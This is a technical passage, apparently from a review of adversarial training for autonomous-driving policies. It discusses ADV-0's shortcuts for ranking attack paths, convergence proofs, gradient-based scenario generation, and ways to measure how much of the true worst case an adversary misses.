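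One way to reduce computation is to rescore 1,000 random scenarios at each update and keep the old scores for the rest. Each score is then about 100 updates old by the time it is replaced. CL4AD, which chooses among recorded scenes, avoids separate scoring runs by scoring a scene only when the policy trains in it, so its scores also go out of date. NCC's theorem covers neither shortcut. Even without them, the theorem is less useful for long lists because its iteration count grows with $B^3$. Going from 4,000 to 100,000 scenarios could multiply that count by up to 15,600.

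A long list may also lack the scenarios that matter. If one in 10,000 random scenarios requires a particular skill, a list of 4,000 has only a 33% chance of containing at least one. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, studied this problem in mazes where a locked door sometimes blocks the way to the goal. As the mazes grew from 13 by 13 squares to 21 by 21, methods that pick from randomly generated mazes fell well behind a trained generator.

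Training that generator was also difficult. A generator that designs a whole maze in advance gets its reward only after the learner has finished, and the reward doesn't show which of the generator's many choices made the maze hard. In the smaller mazes without keys, such a generator performed worst of all the methods and produced little variety. Mead and colleagues instead build each part of the maze when the learner first sees it, so that the generator gets a reward for each part. Their method takes about four times as long to train as the methods that pick from random mazes. It also uses a neural network for the adversary again, which brings back the nonconcave problem that NCC was designed to avoid.

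### ADV-0's two shortcuts

ADV-0 keeps the neural adversary but reduces the computation needed for the search. It considers only 32 candidate paths per scene and estimates the return against each one geometrically, from the policy's recent runs. A batch of 32 scenes has 1,024 candidates, and simulating them all would take up to 82,000 steps, nearly as many as ADV-0 runs in half an hour of training.

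To measure what the estimate loses compared with full simulation, the researchers simulated every candidate in 20 scenes, at four stages of training and with five random seeds. These are the 12,800 full simulations mentioned earlier. They also tried estimating the return by looking up returns from earlier runs in the same or similar scenes, and by training a neural network to predict it.

| How the program ranks the 32 attacks | Rank correlation with true return | Picks the worst attack | Return above the lowest available |
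|---|---|---|---|
| Returns from earlier runs | 0.64 | 44% | 4.4 |
| Trained network | 0.71 | 51% | 3.4 |
| Geometric estimate | 0.77 | 61% | 2.3 |
| Full simulation | 1 | 100% | 0 |

When two attacks differed by more than 5 points in true return, the geometric estimate ranked them correctly 80% of the time. The policy's average return was 43.2 under a random candidate, 29.9 under the attack selected using the estimate, and 27.6 under the exact choice. The estimate therefore achieved 85% of the possible reduction. The worst attack was among the estimate's top four in 84% of cases, so simulating only those four would close much of the remaining gap with an eighth of the simulations needed to test all 32.

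The remaining error in the geometric estimate hardly affects training. When the program ranked attacks by full simulation while updating the generator, the resulting policies crashed in 23.7% of test scenes on average, compared with 24.0% when it used the geometric estimate. The ranking still has to be reasonably good, since an estimate that considered only collisions, with a rank correlation of 0.58, led to a crash rate of 27.0%.

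The shortcuts keep training time manageable. A run of a million steps took 5.9 hours on two graphics processors, compared with 4.0 for CAT. None of five runs of 2 million steps broke down. These results are encouraging, but all the training used only 400 scenes.

#### The convergence theorem and the program

*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* also proves that an idealised ADV-0 converges to a unique equilibrium. The proof works with a value $V(s)$, the best return that the policy can secure from state $s$, and repeatedly replaces it with

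$$\max_a\min_G\Big\{R(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]+\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(G,G_{\text{ref}})\Big\}.$$

Here $R$ is the reward for action $a$, $s'$ is the next state and $G$ is the adversary's distribution over paths. Each replacement multiplies the gap between any two guesses at $V$ by at most $\gamma$. With ADV-0's discount of 0.99, the error at least halves every 69 replacements, so all starting guesses converge to the same answer.

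This result is much stronger than NCC's, but it assumes that both sides solve their problems exactly in every state, which a neural network can't do. The implemented program differs from the theorem in several ways:

- The adversary picks one path per episode from 32 candidates, whereas the theorem lets it choose a new distribution at every step, after seeing the policy's action.
- The program ranks attacks by an estimate of the return.
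- Each side makes a limited number of updates before the other takes its turn.
- The policy maximises its ordinary return, without the KL term that the theorem includes in the value.

The paper acknowledges the gap and presents the theorem as a description of the ideal game, so the evidence that the actual program converges is experimental.

#### When a stronger attack trains a weaker policy

The temperature experiment shows that solving the adversary's problem more exactly can make training worse. ADV-0 comes closest to an exact worst case when it always takes the candidate with the lowest estimated return, but this gave weaker policies than a temperature of 0.1.

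At a temperature of 5, the choice of attacks resembled random sampling. This is odd if the program uses returns in their original units, because an attack that lowers the policy's return by 15 points more than another would still be 20 times as likely to be chosen. The program may therefore rescale the returns first, which is worth checking before reusing a temperature of 0.1.

### Moving scenarios along a gradient

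Lists and candidate sets restrict the adversary to scenarios that someone has already produced. The transport maps of Cheng and colleagues remove that restriction by moving each reference scenario $x$ to a worse version $v$. Instead of solving for the best $v$ from scratch after every change to the policy, their method moves each scenario by a small multiple of

$$\nabla_v\,\ell(\theta,v)-\frac{v-x}{\kappa}.$$

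The first term pushes the scenario towards higher loss, and the second pulls it back towards where it started. The scenario stops moving where its displacement equals $\kappa$ times the slope of the loss. If the loss rises by 0.05 for every metre the gap in a cut-in shrinks, and $\kappa$ is 20, the adversary narrows the gap by one metre.

The convergence proof covers these movements but not the errors of the neural network that learns to imitate them.

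The method needs a loss whose gradient exists everywhere and changes gradually. A crash indicator has zero gradient almost everywhere, so gradient steps would leave a scenario that narrowly avoids a crash unchanged. DRAGEN gets around this by training a network to predict the loss and following the network's gradient, but the adversary then maximises the predicted loss rather than the policy's actual loss. Cheng and colleagues' tests used synthetic data and small images, and didn't involve simulating a sequence of actions.

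### What a missed attack costs

If a policy's true worst-case loss is $W$ and the adversary finds only $W-\epsilon$, reporting the adversary's result as the worst case understates the loss by $\epsilon$. In ADV-0's test, $\epsilon$ averaged 2.3 points of return, even when the worst case was taken over only the 32 candidates.

The damage to the choice of policy is limited if the adversary never misses by more than $\epsilon$. Let $\hat W(\pi)$ be the worst loss found for policy $\pi$, let $\hat\pi$ be the policy with the lowest $\hat W$, and let $\pi^*$ be the truly most robust one. Then

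$$W(\hat\pi)\le\hat W(\hat\pi)+\epsilon\le\hat W(\pi^*)+\epsilon\le W(\pi^*)+\epsilon,$$

so the chosen policy is at most $\epsilon$ worse than the best. But the adversary may miss by different amounts for different policies. A policy whose weaknesses are hard to find then gets an unfair advantage, and training against a weak adversary may favour exactly such policies.

The 2.3 points also exclude attacks outside the candidate set. If the 32 paths were independent draws from the generator, they would have a 28% chance of including at least one from the most damaging 1%. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 300 draws.

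### Checking the adversary's work

For a fixed list of scenarios, the error is easy to calculate. After scoring every scenario once, an engineer can compute the highest value that the penalised adversary could reach,

$$\alpha\log\sum_i q_i\,e^{s_i/\alpha},$$

where $q$ is the reference, and compare it with the value the adversary has actually reached. For policy A at a temperature of 0.4, the highest value is 0.019. An adversary that had left cut-ins at 2% would have reached 0.010, so the engineer would know that it was 0.009 short. The policy doesn't have to be optimal for this check to work, and the scores need only be accurate.

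No such formula is available when a generator can produce endless new scenarios, because nobody can score them all. The evidence then has to come from searching harder for scenarios that make the finished policy fail. One test is to increase the number of candidates from 32 to 320 and then to 3,200, fully simulating each one. If the lowest return keeps falling, the original search wasn't good enough. Even if it levels off, the generator may be unable to produce the worst attacks, so the policy should also be tested against a different kind of attacker.

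Planted faults give a more direct measure. An engineer could make copies of the policy that each ignore other cars in one narrow range of positions, and count how many of these faults the adversary finds. If 60 faults are chosen at random and the adversary finds them all, the engineer can be 95% confident that it misses at most 5% of faults of that kind.

We can judge a search for the worst case only if the set of allowed attacks is clearly defined. In ADV-0's own comparison, the hand-designed heuristic attacker lowered the trained policy's average return to 24.9, while ADV-0 lowered it only to 39.1. If the heuristic attacks belong in the set, ADV-0's search misses the worst case by at least 14 points. If they don't, because real cars can't move that way, the set needs an explicit limit on braking and turning that excludes them. ADV-0's penalty for departing from ordinary traffic makes such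 paths less likely but doesn't rule them out.
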